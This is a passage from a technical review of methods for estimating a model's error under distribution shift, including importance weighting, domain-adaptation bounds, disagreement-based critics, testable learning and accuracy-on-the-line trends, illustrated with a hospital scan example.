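The diagram can also show that the evaluator should not adjust the trial's result. Suppose both hospitals have the same mix of ages, but a fault at the new one records many younger patients as older, so that only 30% appear to be under 65. If neither the doctors nor the model rely on the recorded age, the correct prediction is the trial's original 86%, and the formula above would wrongly give 76%. The records would contain the same numbers if the new hospital's patients really were older, so someone who knows the hospitals has to decide where the arrow from S belongs.

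### Outcomes recorded only for some patients

Hospitals often know the outcome only for patients whom a doctor chose to test. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) estimates a model's error in a new setting when the training labels are selective in this way and the inputs have shifted. Besides covariate shift and overlap, the method assumes that the decision to test depends only on recorded features and that every kind of patient has some chance of being tested.

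In the shadow example, suppose the first hospital confirmed the diagnosis of 90% of patients with a shadow and 10% of the others. Of the 292 patients with a confirmed diagnosis, the model is wrong about 76, or 26%, although its error rate among all patients there is 12%. Applying the covariate weights to the 292 raises the estimate to 30%. To correct for both problems, the evaluator divides each covariate weight by the chance that such a patient's diagnosis was confirmed. The new weights are 1.875/0.9 = 2.08 for patients with a shadow and 0.724/0.1 = 7.24 for those without. With these weights, the 72 confirmed false alarms and four confirmed misses count as 179 errors per 1,000 patients, which is 17.9% again.

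Ulichney and Coston improve on this direct weighting. Their estimator first predicts the model's error for each kind of patient and averages the predictions over the target patients. To correct this average, it adds the weighted gap between actual and predicted errors among the labelled patients. If either the error predictions or the weights are accurate, mistakes in the other do little harm to the estimate.

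They tested the estimator on the eICU database, which covers more than 200,000 admissions to American intensive care units. They trained a model at a hospital with fairly average patients and estimated its error at three others. One had younger patients and more African Americans, another had more white patients, and the third had older patients. In the main experiment, the patients' features were real, but the researchers simulated the outcomes so they would know the true error. They made older patients more likely both to have the outcome and to lack a label, and kept the overall share of labelled patients near 30%.

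Their estimator had the smallest bias at all three hospitals. The methods were closer in root-mean-square error, which also counts random scatter. A method that corrected only for covariate shift did about as well as theirs at the first hospital, as did one that corrected only for missing labels at the second. At the third, the results were too uncertain to rank the methods.

The covariate-only method in the comparison calculated its weights from all the training hospital's patients, labelled or not. It might have done better if it had treated only the labelled patients as the training distribution. Ordinary covariate-shift weighting would then make the same correction as Ulichney and Coston's combined weight, which is proportional to the ratio of target patients to labelled training patients with the same input.

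The simulation used the same formula for outcomes at every hospital, so it tested the calculation under covariate shift but not whether real hospitals satisfy that assumption. Ulichney and Coston also used real results from four laboratory tests, including markers of heart strain and low blood oxygen. For the heart-strain marker, the uncorrected error was significantly lower than their estimate at two hospitals. The untested patients' results are unknown, so this experiment cannot show which figure was more accurate.

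In further simulations, every method became biased when the outcome's probability given the inputs changed, or when an unrecorded factor affected both testing and outcomes. For example, a doctor may order a test because a patient looks unwell in a way that the record leaves out.

### Different patients or faulty records

A fault in the equipment could also cause the rise in shadows at the new hospital. Suppose the hospital's patients are exactly like those in training, but dirt on the scanner adds a false shadow to 28% of the scans that should have none. Then 45% of scans show a shadow, as before, but the model's error rate is 31%. Neither covariate weights nor label weights would reveal this. Cleaning the scanner would bring the error rate back to 12%.

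*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem in company data. One of its examples is a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music-streaming service. Subscribers who listen less are more likely to leave. But if the software fails to match some subscribers with their listening records, it enters their listening as zero, even though they listen as much as before and are no more likely to leave.

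The researchers estimated the model's F1 score, which combines the share of leavers it catches with the share of its predictions of leaving that are correct. When listening had really fallen, importance weighting was off by an average of 0.01, compared with 0.12 for assuming that performance had not changed. When the researchers set half of the users' listening records to zero, weighting was off by 0.16, which was worse than the 0.09 for assuming no change.

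Leest and colleagues propose a method that uses logs many data systems already keep, such as whether a match succeeded or how old the stored data are. The evaluator reproduces the fault on older, labelled data and weights those data using only information that the fault did not affect. They tested the method with simulated faults on twelve public prediction tasks and three datasets that covered a period of time. When the fault was missing data, the method's accuracy estimates on the twelve tasks were off by 1.7 points on average, compared with 2.6 for weighting alone and 3.4 for assuming no change.

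The combined method usually had the smallest error, but when data were missing, assuming no change gave a more accurate estimate of the F1 score of a model that predicted loan defaults. The test was also easier than real monitoring, because in the main experiments the researchers gave the method information about which faults they had introduced. When they introduced several faults but identified only some of them, the estimates got worse.

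In a twelve-week demonstration on the streaming data, the method missed a sharp fall in performance in the eighth week. The share of subscribers who left had nearly doubled from the week before, and performance fell even without the simulated faults. Leest and colleagues did not establish the cause, but it could have been a concept shift, in which subscribers with the same recorded habits became more likely to leave.

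### How often the relationship stays the same

If researchers have labels from both settings, they can measure afterwards how much of a drop in performance came from changed inputs. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) does this with a shared distribution that gives most weight to inputs common in both settings. The method splits the drop into three steps. The first moves from the training inputs to the shared inputs while keeping the old probability of each label given the input. The second switches to the new label probabilities, and the third moves to the target inputs. Only the second step measures a change in the label probabilities.

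*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to American census records and to data on taxis and traffic accidents. In 87% of the 169 pairs of training and target settings where accuracy fell by more than eight points, changes in label probabilities accounted for more than half of the drop. The paper's introduction gives this figure as 80%. When a model trained on New York taxi journeys moved to Bogotá, these changes accounted for all of a 16-point drop. They accounted for only 13% of a six-point drop in accuracy at predicting public health insurance between 2010 and 2017.

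These figures are evidence against assuming covariate shift by default, but they don't represent deployments in general, because every pair had a large drop in performance and all the data were tabular. Liu and colleagues expect the relationship between input and label to change less often in images and text, where people usually assign the label by looking at the input.

The figures count label shift as well as concept shift, because both contribute to the middle step. If the new hospital in the shadow example differs from training only by label shift, the method would attribute about 1.4 points of the three-point rise in error to changed label probabilities. Label-shift weights might therefore be able to handle some of the drops that Liu and colleagues measured.

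Whether covariate shift holds also depends on which inputs the model has. A model trained to predict whether Californians earned more than $50,000 was 10.3 points less accurate in Puerto Rico, and 89% of the loss came from changes in the probability of a high income for people with the same inputs. When Liu and colleagues added a variable for how well people speak English, the loss fell to 2.1 points. Without that variable, people with the same recorded characteristics were more likely to have a high income in one place than in the other. In medicine, *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) lists unrecorded factors, such as genetic alterations, and differences in standards of care as sources of concept shift.

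A model can perform worse at another hospital partly because the mix of patients is different, so a poor result there does not by itself show that the relationship changed. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) compared a model's performance at its development hospitals with its performance at an outside one. The usual comparison showed a gap whichever of four hospitals was the outside one. The result changed when the comparison included only outside patients who resembled those in the development data.

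Later work has also made the measurements more precise. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) looks for subgroups whose performance fell and tests whether changes in a few variables can explain the fall. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift is not well defined when the two settings do not cover the same inputs, and proposes a replacement that researchers can estimate from finite samples. The replacement matters most when the inputs overlap little, because researchers cannot compare label probabilities for an input that occurs in only one setting.

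### What can be checked without target labels

| Assumption | What unlabelled target data can show |
|---|---|
| Overlap | Whether some target inputs are rare or absent in training |
| Label shift | Whether any mix of the training labels could produce the target inputs |
| Covariate shift | Nothing, apart from overlap |
| Testing depended only on recorded features | Nothing |

Overlap is the easiest assumption to examine. *FLUXtrapolation* (2026), a benchmark for predicting the exchange of carbon and water between ecosystems and the air, measures the change in inputs by how accurately a classifier can tell training inputs from test inputs. With balanced classes, 50% accuracy means the classifier cannot tell them apart. High accuracy is a warning, although the classifier may have picked up a difference that doesn't affect the model's errors. The largest weights and the effective sample size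 show more directly whether the estimate depends on a few cases.

Label shift limits how the inputs can change, so a 90% share of shadows would have ruled it out. Lipton and colleagues propose testing for it by weighting the training inputs by the estimated label weights and comparing the result with the target inputs. The evaluator has already used the actual 45% share of shadows to calculate the weights, so this test needs a second feature, such as fever. Suppose 60% of ill patients and 20% of healthy patients in training had a fever. If half of the new hospital's patients are ill, then under label shift 40% of all its patients should have a fever. A share of 25% in a large sample would rule out exact label shift. A share of 40% would support it only modestly, because the illness could have changed in ways that leave the overall shares of shadows and fevers the same.

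The covariate shift assumption allows any mix of inputs, so unlabelled data can reveal a lack of overlap but cannot otherwise be used to show that it is false. Ulichney and Coston acknowledge that neither covariate shift nor their assumption about testing can be tested directly with the data their method uses.

Liu and colleagues found that even a small labelled sample from the target was valuable. At the new hospital, label shift implies that 89% of patients with a shadow are ill, while covariate shift implies 67%. If doctors confirmed the diagnoses of 40 randomly chosen patients with shadows, they would expect to find about 36 ill under label shift and 27 under covariate shift, which is usually enough to tell the two apart. Measuring the error rate directly would take a few hundred diagnoses. But the smaller sample is enough only if one of the two assumptions is true, and a result of 20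 ill patients would be strong evidence against both.

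## Upper bounds on error from unlabelled target data

An evaluator enforcing a limit on the error rate may care more about how high the rate could be than about its most likely value. An upper bound is a value that the true error rate should not exceed, and it helps only if it is within the limit. Like importance weighting, the methods below use the training data and the new hospital's unlabelled scans, but they rely on other assumptions and don't require the evaluator to choose between label shift and covariate shift.

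### The classic bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the bound from which most later ones descend. It compares the model with a family of rules, H, that includes the model itself. For the shadow model, H can be the four rules that look only at the shadow: label everyone ill, label everyone healthy, label patients with a shadow ill, or label patients without one ill. The bound is

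error under Q ≤ error under P + ½d + λ

The HΔH distance, d, measures how much the training and target inputs differ, based on how often rules in H disagree with each other. Each pair of rules has one disagreement rate on training inputs and another on target inputs, and d is twice the largest difference between these two rates for any pair. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error of any one rule in H, meaning its error rate under P plus its error rate under Q.

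The proof takes three steps. Call the model h and the rule with the lowest combined error h\*.

1. In the target, h can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where the two disagree. Its error rate is therefore at most h\*'s error rate plus their rate of disagreement.
2. By the definition of d, they disagree at most ½d more often in the target than in training.
3. In training, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their training error rates.

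Adding these up gives the bound, because h\*'s two error rates make λ.

In the shadow example, the share of scans with a shadow rises from 24% to 45%, so ½d is 21 points. Under label shift, the rule with the lowest combined error is the shadow model itself, whose errors of 12% on the source data and 15% on the target data add up to 27%. The bound on target error is therefore 12% + 21% + 27% = 60%, while the true target error is 15%.

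The bound is so loose because h and h\* are the same rule here. They never disagree, but the bound still allows 21 points for extra disagreement in the target. The bound is also circular, because λ includes the model's own target error rate. The inequality amounts to 15% ≤ 45% + 15% and would hold for any target error rate.

The bound is more useful when the label is clear from the input. If some rule sorts photographs of cats and dogs with 1% error in both the training and target settings, λ is at most 2%. A model with a training error rate of 3% and a ½d of 2 percentage points would then have a bound of 7%.

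These calculations treat the input distributions as known. With finite samples, the theorem adds an allowance for sampling error that must cover every pair of rules at once. For the four shadow rules and 1,000 scans from each hospital, the published formula adds about 74 percentage points at 95% confidence. This is very cautious, because 1,000 scans are enough to estimate the share with a shadow to within about three points.

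### Why λ needs target labels

The evaluator can estimate the first two terms from the training data and the new scans, but λ depends on the new hospital's diagnoses. For the same scans, λ is 12% if everyone there with a shadow is ill and nobody else is, but about 93% if 41% of patients with a shadow are ill and so is everyone without one. Even the lowest possible λ gives a bound of 45%, so this bound cannot show that the model meets the 16% limit.

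Redko and colleagues mark about two thirds of the domain adaptation bounds in their table as containing a term that researchers cannot estimate. Ben-David and colleagues treat λ as a measure of whether adaptation is possible, because if no single rule works in both places, training on one cannot be expected to produce a good rule for the other. They regard a small λ as the most relevant case.

A developer who reduces the visible terms may increase λ without noticing. Suppose the evaluator applies the covariate weights to the training patients, so that 45% of them have a shadow. The distance falls to zero and the training error rate becomes 17.9%, so the visible part of the bound drops from 33% to 17.9%. But λ rises from 27% to 33%, so the whole bound falls only from 60% to 51%. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, warns that reweighting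 can increase λ by an arbitrary amount.

Stavropoulos also tightens the bound by replacing both visible terms with a single term, which he calls the shift multiaccuracy error. For each rule in H, he subtracts the rule's training error rate from the model's rate of disagreement with that rule on target inputs. The shift multiaccuracy error is the largest of these differences. In the example, it comes from the rule that labels everyone healthy. The model disagrees with that rule on 45% of the new scans, and the rule mislabels 20% of training patients, so the difference is 25 points and the bound is 25% + 27% = 52%.

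Training a model to reduce this measure can lower the bound further but may produce a worse model. For example, a rule could label patients ill at random with the probabilities found in the training data, two thirds for patients with a shadow and one in 19 for those without. This lowers the bound to 40%, but the rule's true error rate under label shift is 28.5%, almost twice that of the original model.

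The distance is also hard to calculate exactly. Ben-David and colleagues show that the evaluator can calculate a distance of this type by finding the rule that best separates training inputs from target inputs. For most useful families of rules, finding the best one takes too much computation, so they approximate it with an ordinary trained classifier. If that classifier misses a difference between the hospitals, the calculated distance will be too small and the resulting bound may be too low.

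A flexible family creates the opposite problem, because differences that have nothing to do with illness can make the distance large. Suppose the new hospital's scanner prints its name in a corner of every image. A neural network can then separate the two sets of images perfectly, and if the family contains two rules that disagree on exactly the new images, ½d is 100 points. A simpler family would lower the distance but might contain no rule that works well at both hospitals, which would raise λ.

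### A critic for one model

The classic bound covers every rule in H, but the hospital wants to know about only one. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, therefore keep the model fixed and train a second model, the critic, to agree with it on training inputs and disagree with it on target inputs. The critic's disagreement discrepancy is its rate of disagreement with the model on target inputs minus the rate on training inputs.

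If the critic's answers were the correct labels, the model's error rate would rise in the target by exactly this discrepancy. The true labels also have a discrepancy, which is the shift term from Zhao's equation. Rosenfeld and Garg assume that it is no larger than the critic's, because they chose the critic to make the model look bad, whereas nobody chose the true labels that way.

Under this assumption, with probability at least 1 − δ,

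error under Q ≤ measured training error + measured discrepancy + √[(n + 4m) ln(1/δ) / (2nm)]

where n is the number of labelled training cases and m the number of target inputs. Both samples have to be separate from the data used to train the critic.

At the new hospital, the best critic labels everyone healthy. It disagrees with the model about every patient with a shadow, who make up 45% of patients in the target and 24% in training. So the discrepancy is 21 points, and the bound is 12% + 21% = 33%. With 1,000 cases from each hospital and δ = 5%, the last term adds nearly nine points to the bound.

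Rosenfeld and Garg state their assumption for inputs that each have one correct label, but note that the analysis extends to uncertain labels. In the shadow example, patients with the same input can have different diagnoses, so it is simplest to apply the assumption directly to the error gap and assume that the error rate rises by at most 21 points. It rises by three points under label shift and about six under covariate shift. Even if a dirty scanner caused the extra shadows, the error rate would be 31%, which is still within the bound. The bound would fail if fewer than about a third of patients with a shadow were ill and patients without one were as healthy as in training.

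A bound of 33% is too high to clear the model for use. Ignoring sampling error, the bound would have been low enough only if between 20% and 28% of the new scans had a shadow. The method can also wrongly clear a model when the labels change but the inputs don't. If 24% of scans still showed a shadow but only half of those patients were ill, the method would return a bound of 12%, but the true error rate would be 16%.

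For real images, Rosenfeld and Garg used a linear classifier as the critic, with either the network's internal features or its output scores (one per possible answer) as input. They tested the method on 11 image datasets, including satellite photographs and medical images, with δ = 1%. The table compares it with Garg and colleagues' confidence-based method, which aims for a close estimate but offers no guarantee. The last two columns are for models built with domain-adversarial training, which makes the network's internal features for training and target inputs hard to tell apart.

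| Method | Other models: true error within the figure | Other models: average gap from true error | Domain-adversarial: true error within the figure | Domain-adversarial: average gap from true error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic on features | 100% | 28 points | 100% | 19 points |
| Critic on output scores | 99% | 15 points | 75% | 9 points |
| The same, without the sampling term | 76% | 8 points | 42% | 6 points |
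| Confidence-based estimate | 30% | 7 points | 18% | 8 points |

For models trained in other ways, the critic on output scores almost always gave a valid bound, but its average gap was about twice that of the estimate. Small samples explain part of the gap. Some target sets had as few as 68 images, for which the sampling term alone is at least 18 points. The researchers also added a safety margin to the estimates. On new datasets, the adjusted estimates gave valid bounds a little less often than intended, and their average gap was larger than the critic's.

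Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that, apart from sampling error, the assumption is equivalent to the bound, so a sceptic can object that it only restates the conclusion. Its support therefore comes from the benchmarks and from earlier evidence that simple classifiers built on a network's features can do well on shifted images. But the assumption is clear enough that its failures can sometimes be predicted. Domain-adversarial training hides the differences a critic needs, so Rosenfeld and Garg expected the bound to be less reliable for models trained this way. The drop from 99% to 75% confirms this.

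### Critics that miss the largest disagreement

The bound also depends on how well the critic is trained. Disagreement is hard to maximise directly because a small change to the critic usually changes none of its answers. Researchers instead minimise a loss, a smooth score that should be lowest for the critic they want. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that when there are more than two possible answers, the loss used by Rosenfeld and Garg can be lowest for the wrong critic, even with unlimited data. A related loss used to detect harmful shifts has the same flaw.

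Suppose a model chooses among ten diagnoses and has a training error rate of 12%. One kind of scan makes up 40% of the training data and 48% of the target data. The best critic disagrees with the model on those scans and agrees on the rest, which gives a discrepancy of 8 points and raises the error bound to 20%. But Rosenfeld and Garg's loss compares the critic's score for the model's answer with the average of its scores for the other nine. On scans that are only slightly more common in the target data, this loss is lowest when the critic agrees with the model. The measured discrepancy is then zero and the bound is 12%, so the model would wrongly appear to meet a 16% error limit. This problem does not arise when there are only two possible answers, as in the shadow example.

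Marchant and colleagues replace the disagreement part of the loss with −log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the critic assigns to the model's answer. This penalises the critic for agreeing with the model on target inputs, without favouring any particular alternative answer. They state that minimising the new loss maximises disagreement for any number of possible answers.

That claim needs a qualification. In the example with ten diagnoses, the new loss is lowest when p is about 45%. If the critic spreads the other 55% evenly over the other nine diagnoses, the model's answer is still the critic's first choice, so the critic counts as agreeing. Counting the critic as disagreeing whenever p is below one half would fix this.

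The new loss did better in practice. Marchant and colleagues repeated Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments on 130 combinations of shift and model, and the new loss found the largest discrepancy in almost 80% of them. In a harder test, they altered target images to push the true error as far above the bound as possible. The new loss found the largest discrepancy in 87.5% of cases when no images were altered and in all cases when half were altered.

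It also helped to detect harmful shifts in heart-disease records with five levels of severity. With ten patients per sample, the area under the ROC curve (the probability that the test scores a shifted sample higher than an unshifted one) rose from 0.82 with the earlier loss to 0.91, and with 20 patients it rose from 0.91 to 0.98.

A larger discrepancy makes the bound higher, and so more likely to be valid. With either loss, the error rates still exceeded the bounds more often than the stated δ when δ was small. Rosenfeld and Garg had not found this in their check, possibly because it left out domain-adversarial models, which Marchant and colleagues' experiments included.

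### Algorithms that may refuse

Computer scientists have also looked for guarantees that do not depend on a critic's search going well. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, let the algorithm refuse. It receives labelled training cases and unlabelled target inputs, and either returns a model or rejects the target. It has to meet two conditions, each with high probability:

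- **Soundness**: if it returns a model, the model has a low error rate in the target.
- **Completeness**: if the target inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, it returns a model.

Without completeness, an algorithm could satisfy the definition by always refusing. The target inputs can have any distribution, but the theorems restrict the training inputs, typically to a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution.

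The error rate that the algorithm guarantees depends on the labels. If some rule in a known class is right about every patient in both places, the guaranteed error rate is at most ε, which the user chooses. Otherwise, the bound is a multiple of λ, plus ε. Klivans and colleagues prove that some dependence on λ is unavoidable.

One of their tests calculates the mean of each measurement in the target data, and of each product of up to k measurements. It rejects the target if any of these means differs too much from its value in training. The test works for classes in which every rule lies between two polynomials of degree k on all possible inputs, including those that never occurred in training, and the average gap between the polynomials is small in training. If the means match, the gap is small in the target too, so a polynomial that fits the training labels also fits the target labels.

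Another test suits halfspaces, which are rules that compare a weighted sum of measurements with a threshold. Training data can often locate the true boundary to within a narrow zone, where the halfspaces that remain plausible disagree. The algorithm then only has to check that few target patients fall in that zone.

The table gives running times for some model classes, where d is now the number of measurements per patient. O(·) omits constant factors, and Õ(·) also omits logarithmic factors.

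| Model class | Training inputs | Labels | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces through the origin | Standardised, single-peaked (log-concave) | Any, guarantee depends on λ | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| All halfspaces | Gaussian | One halfspace is always right | d^O(log 1/ε) |
| All halfspaces | Gaussian | Any, guarantee depends on λ | d^Õ(1/ε²) |
| Decision trees of size s | Independent fair coin flips | Any, guarantee depends on λ | d^O(log(s/ε)) |

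"Polynomial" is the only entry that is safely practical as d grows and ε shrinks. Stavropoulos proved that, under his stricter definition of soundness, a broad class of algorithms needs at least d^Ω(1/ε) time for all halfspaces with arbitrary labels, where Ω hides a constant factor. If the hidden factors were 1, ten measurements (d = 10) and an ε of 10% would require between 10^10 and 10^100 steps.

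Some classes of rules are harder to certify than to learn. Monotone rules are one example: they never change their answer from ill to healthy when a yes/no symptom changes from no to yes. With d symptoms, ordinary learning takes time exponential in roughly the square root of d, but Klivans and colleagues prove that certification takes time exponential in d. There may also be too little unlabelled data to certify a rule. *Relatively Smart* (Dughmi and Pour, 2026) gives an example with n equally common kinds of input, where one labelled case is enough to learn a good rule but certifying it takes about √n unlabelled cases.

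Later papers have found efficient algorithms for more cases. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift*, studied rules requiring several halfspace conditions at once. They assume that at least a fraction ε of training cases carry each label, and prove that without this assumption, even a single halfspace has no polynomial-time algorithm of the usual kind.

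In *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2024) separated training from testing, so that a hospital could check a model someone else had trained. Like Rosenfeld and Garg, they measure disagreement around one fixed model. For intersections of halfspaces, their test checks whether unusually many target patients lie near the model's decision boundary, and it runs in polynomial time. It also accepts many harmless shifts, whereas the original definition requires acceptance only when the inputs have not changed.

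*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends this work to neural networks that predict a number. For a network with one hidden layer of smooth S-shaped (sigmoid) units, its algorithm runs in polynomial time if the training inputs are bounded and no polynomial of them gets most of its size from very rare cases. For more general networks, the algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the number of units in the first layer. The target labels must also not be too extreme, and the paper proves that some such limit is necessary.

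An algorithm of this kind would probably refuse at the new hospital, because the share of scans with a shadow has risen from 24% to 45%. A refusal is not evidence that the model would do badly, and under label shift its error rate would be an acceptable 15%. Acceptance would not necessarily show that the model works well, either. The simplest guarantee requires a rule that is always right, and no rule based on the shadow is, since a third of training patients with a shadow are healthy. The usual guarantee for imperfect rules limits the error rate to λ, plus the lowest training error rate in the class, plus ε. Even at a hospital identical to the first, where λ is 24% and the lowest training error rate is 12%, that limit would be more than 36%, while the model's true error rate would be 12%.

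The two conditions also allow any concept shift that does not change the inputs. Suppose 24% of scans at another hospital show a shadow, as in training, but every diagnosis is reversed. The algorithm must accept because the inputs have not changed, yet the shadow model would misdiagnose 88% of patients. The guarantee would still be true because λ would be 100%, but the hospital could not discover the value of λ without diagnoses of its own.

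## Predicting accuracy from trends across models and from model outputs

Upper bounds on a model's error are often too high to justify using the model. An evaluator who wants a closer estimate can instead use patterns such as how other models' accuracy changed between the same two settings, or how the model's confidence changes on new inputs. Estimates based on these patterns can be too low as well as too high.

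### A line through many models

Miller and colleagues (2021) compared many models' accuracy on new data from the training distribution (in-distribution accuracy) with their accuracy on data from a different distribution (out-of-distribution accuracy). On many standard tests, the two were almost perfectly correlated, a pattern researchers call accuracy-on-the-line.

The points fall on a straight line only after a probit transform, written Φ⁻¹. This replaces an accuracy with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the curve below it, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The transform stretches the scale near 100%. A rise from 98% to 99% counts for as much as a rise from 50% to 61%. The line is

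Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) + b

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) fitted such lines to more than 150 models on each of several tests. One test was CIFAR-10.1, a set of small photographs collected to imitate the test set of an older benchmark, CIFAR-10. The line for this test had slope a = 0.842 and intercept b = −0.216, and it accounted for 99.9% of the variation between models. It predicts that a new model with 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 should get 80.6% on CIFAR-10.1, and one with 95% should get 87.9%.

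Suppose someone had tested two older models on patients with confirmed diagnoses at the new hospital in the shadow example. One model fell from 80% accuracy in training to 75% at the hospital, and the other from 85% to 80%. On a probit scale, the line through these points has a slope of 0.86 and an intercept of −0.05. For a new model with a 12% error rate in training, the line predicts an error rate of 16.8% at the hospital, just over the 16% limit.

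Two points always lie on a line, so the hospital would need several more models to learn whether there is a trend. If each older model's accuracy was measured on 250 patients, it could easily be wrong by five percentage points, which is too much for a prediction this close to the limit. If the hospital still has those scans and diagnoses, it can test the new model on them directly. The line is most useful when only the old results survive, or when the vendor can see the results but not the patients' data.

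A line fitted for one hospital also does not apply to another. Even among the six tests where Baek and colleagues found a close fit, the slope ranged from 0.76 to 0.95. The fit was poor on two others: the line accounted for 74% of the variation in a test on wildlife photographs and only 26% in Camelyon17, where models detect tumours in tissue slides from different hospitals.

Mania and Sra partly explain the trend. They assume that a less accurate model rarely gets a case right that a more accurate one gets wrong, and show that better models then keep most of their advantage in a new setting, as long as the mix of cases does not change too much. The assumption fails if the better model owes its advantage to a spurious feature.

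### Subsets where the trend reverses

A trend across a whole dataset can hide the opposite trend in most of it. Suppose model A has an in-distribution accuracy of 85% and model B 90%. At a new hospital, A is correct for 82% of the patients in a group that makes up three quarters of the total, and for 50% of the rest. B is correct for 80% of the patients in both groups. B is more accurate overall (80% against 74%), as its higher in-distribution accuracy would suggest, but it is less accurate than A for three quarters of the patients.

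Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such groups in six datasets. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each, with different architectures, pre-training and settings. Their search, called OODSelect, works as follows:

1. Record each model's in-distribution accuracy and which target examples it gets right.
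2. Choose a subset size, and give every target example a weight between 0 and 1.
3. Adjust the weights step by step to make the correlation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on the weighted examples as low as possible. A penalty keeps the total weight near the chosen size, and most weights end up close to 0 or 1.

The researchers trained 1,800 models on four public collections of chest X-rays to separate images with an abnormal finding from those without, and used a fifth collection as the target. The correlation was +0.86 across all 71,433 target images, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000, about three quarters of them. Subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower also made up about half of a set of online comments, 40% of the tissue slides from one hospital and 25% of those from another. In a test on sketches of objects, the largest such subset was only 6%.

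Searching through thousands of images for a negative correlation can turn one up by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues selected each subset with one group of models and measured the correlation with a separate group. The correlation was weaker but still negative when the two groups had no architectures in common. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. Subsets of the images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so hard or mislabelled images alone do not explain the negative correlation. Using only the models' ranks gave similar results, which rules out a few unusual models as the cause.

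These controls show that the reversal holds for new models, but not that it holds for new patients. Each subset consists of particular images, so a hospital would need to know whether its own patients are like those in the subset. The chest X-ray subset differed from the full collection in sex, race, medical devices and one category of pleural disease (disease of the lining around the lungs), but had almost the same share of normal X-rays. Salaudeen and colleagues also tried choosing the images least like the training data, as measured by CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. This usually gave positive correlations, so looking for unusual scans may not identify the affected patients.

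The researchers also tested models like CLIP without training them on these datasets. Accuracy on the selected subsets still rose with accuracy on the original training distribution, with correlations between 0.62 and 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against treating this as evidence of robustness, because they had not deliberately trained these models on either distribution, and the models' web training data may already have included both sets of images.

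### When the more accurate model does worse

The trend can reverse for a whole target dataset too. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) studied the tissue slides of Camelyon17 in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They started from ten networks trained with different random seeds. They retrained only the last layer of each, with ten new seeds and one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. They then trained 24,000 more with a method that pushes models to rely on different features.

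For nearly every starting network, the retrained models that did better on slides from the training hospitals did worse on slides from the new one. The pattern was clearer among the more varied models. As their accuracy on slides from the training hospitals increased, their accuracy at the new hospital first rose and then fell.

Earlier studies had mostly compared finished models with different architectures. When Teney and colleagues kept only the models trained for ten passes through the data and plotted all ten starting networks on one graph, the inverse trend disappeared. These models had similar in-distribution accuracy, but their accuracy at the new hospital varied widely. They also found inverse trends in four of five further datasets. In one, models sorted research paper abstracts from a different period than the training data into 172 subject categories.

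Developers usually keep the version of a model with the highest in-distribution accuracy. If versions with higher in-distribution accuracy tend to be less accurate in the new setting, they discard the ones that would have done best there.

Wrong labels in the training data can produce an inverse trend. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 models to recognise objects in satellite images. They gave the training data a spurious feature by linking the type of object to the region of the world, and added label noise with a probability of 50%. Among models that had fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, those with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to have lower accuracy on the target. Without the wrong labels, the correlation was positive even with the spurious feature present. It was also positive, but weaker, among models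 that had not fitted all the wrong labels.

Sanyal and colleagues argue that a model has to memorise a wrong label using details that have nothing to do with the task. These details do little harm on the training distribution, but each one gives a change in the inputs another way to affect the answer. For linear models, they prove a lower bound on the probability that a shift turns a right answer into a wrong one. The bound rises with the number of irrelevant features the model uses, provided that each has some minimum weight, the shift tends to push against them, and the model's margin for error is limited. In simulations with wrong labels, more training data raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered accuracy on the target distribution.

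A noise rate of 50% is extreme. In a second experiment, on coloured images of handwritten digits, the correlation stayed positive at low noise rates and turned negative at higher ones. A hospital with a few wrong diagnoses in its records has less reason to expect a negative correlation, especially if the vendor stopped training before the model memorised those errors.

### One shifted test set as a guide to another

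A vendor might offer good results from a different hospital as evidence that its model is robust. Those results could reflect both the model's ordinary accuracy, which the buyer already knows, and some further ability to cope with change. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tried to measure that further ability for language models in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*.

The task was natural language inference, deciding how one sentence relates logically to another, such as whether one follows from the other. The researchers fine-tuned two families of models, OPT and OLMo 2, on up to 128 examples from one dataset and tested them on seven others. They saved versions of each model at intervals during training. For each test set, they fitted a curve that predicted a version's accuracy on that set from its in-distribution accuracy, and recorded how far its actual accuracy fell above or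 below the curve. They then checked whether versions that beat the prediction on one test set also beat it on another.

They found no consistent pattern. Two test sets could have a positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and neither larger models nor a different training set made the correlations reliably stronger. Raw accuracies also varied widely. The largest OPT model, fine-tuned on the SNLI dataset, was 86.0% accurate on one of the other test sets and 49.7% accurate on another, where guessing would give 50%.

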